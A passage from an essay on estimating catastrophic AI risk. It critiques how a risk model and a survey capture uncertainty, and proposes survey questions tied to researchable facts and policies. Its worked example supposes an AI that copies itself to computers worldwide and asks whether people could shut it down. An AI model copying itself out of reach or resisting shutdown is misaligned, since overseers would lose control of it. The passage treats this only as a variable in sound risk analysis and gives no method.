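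On this interpretation, a wide spread is a reason to look for informative research, but it doesn't show that such research exists, and it isn't evidence that the danger is small. The MTAIR model bases the width of its distributions on disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers, which may be much larger or smaller than the amount evidence could change any one reviewer's estimate. Users who want to know how far their own views might shift would have to choose the width themselves.

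### What a survey would have to ask

Bates's survey asked for one number per link. To support the advice to funders, a survey would need to connect those numbers to facts that people could investigate and to actions they could take:

1. Name a question that researchers might settle, such as whether people could shut down an AI that had copied itself to computers around the world.
2. Ask for the probability of each answer, and for the risk of catastrophe given each.
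3. Ask how a particular policy would change the risk in each case, and whether it would also change the probability of the answers.
4. Ask how likely a proposed study is to find the right answer in time for anyone to use it.

The second step would distinguish between the two people who both say 50 percent. If the question were how hard alignment is, the first person would put the risk at 50 percent whatever the answer, while the second would put it at either 1 or 99 percent, depending on the answer.

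Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that people could shut down such an AI, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent if they could and 25 percent if they couldn't. The overall risk is then 11.2 percent. A policy that raised the chance of shutdown to 70 percent would lower the overall risk to 8.9 percent, while one that halved the 25 percent risk would lower it to 6.2 percent. With these separate estimates, and not just the 11.2 percent total, a funder could compare each policy's benefit with its cost, and with the cost of a study that might first settle whether people could shut the AI down.

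The choice of questions would still affect the answers. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes a similar point about the layers in a risk model. It starts with four layers of protection that each have a 50 percent chance of failing, for a total risk of 6.25 percent, and argues that the estimate has to change once an analyst notices that two of the layers overlap.

The replies would also still be opinions, but researchers could test part of them by asking the same people again later. Between their two rounds, for example, the superforecasters more than halved their median for the containment link. If each had said at the start how far their estimate might move, and why, the second round would have shown whether they had judged their own uncertainty well.
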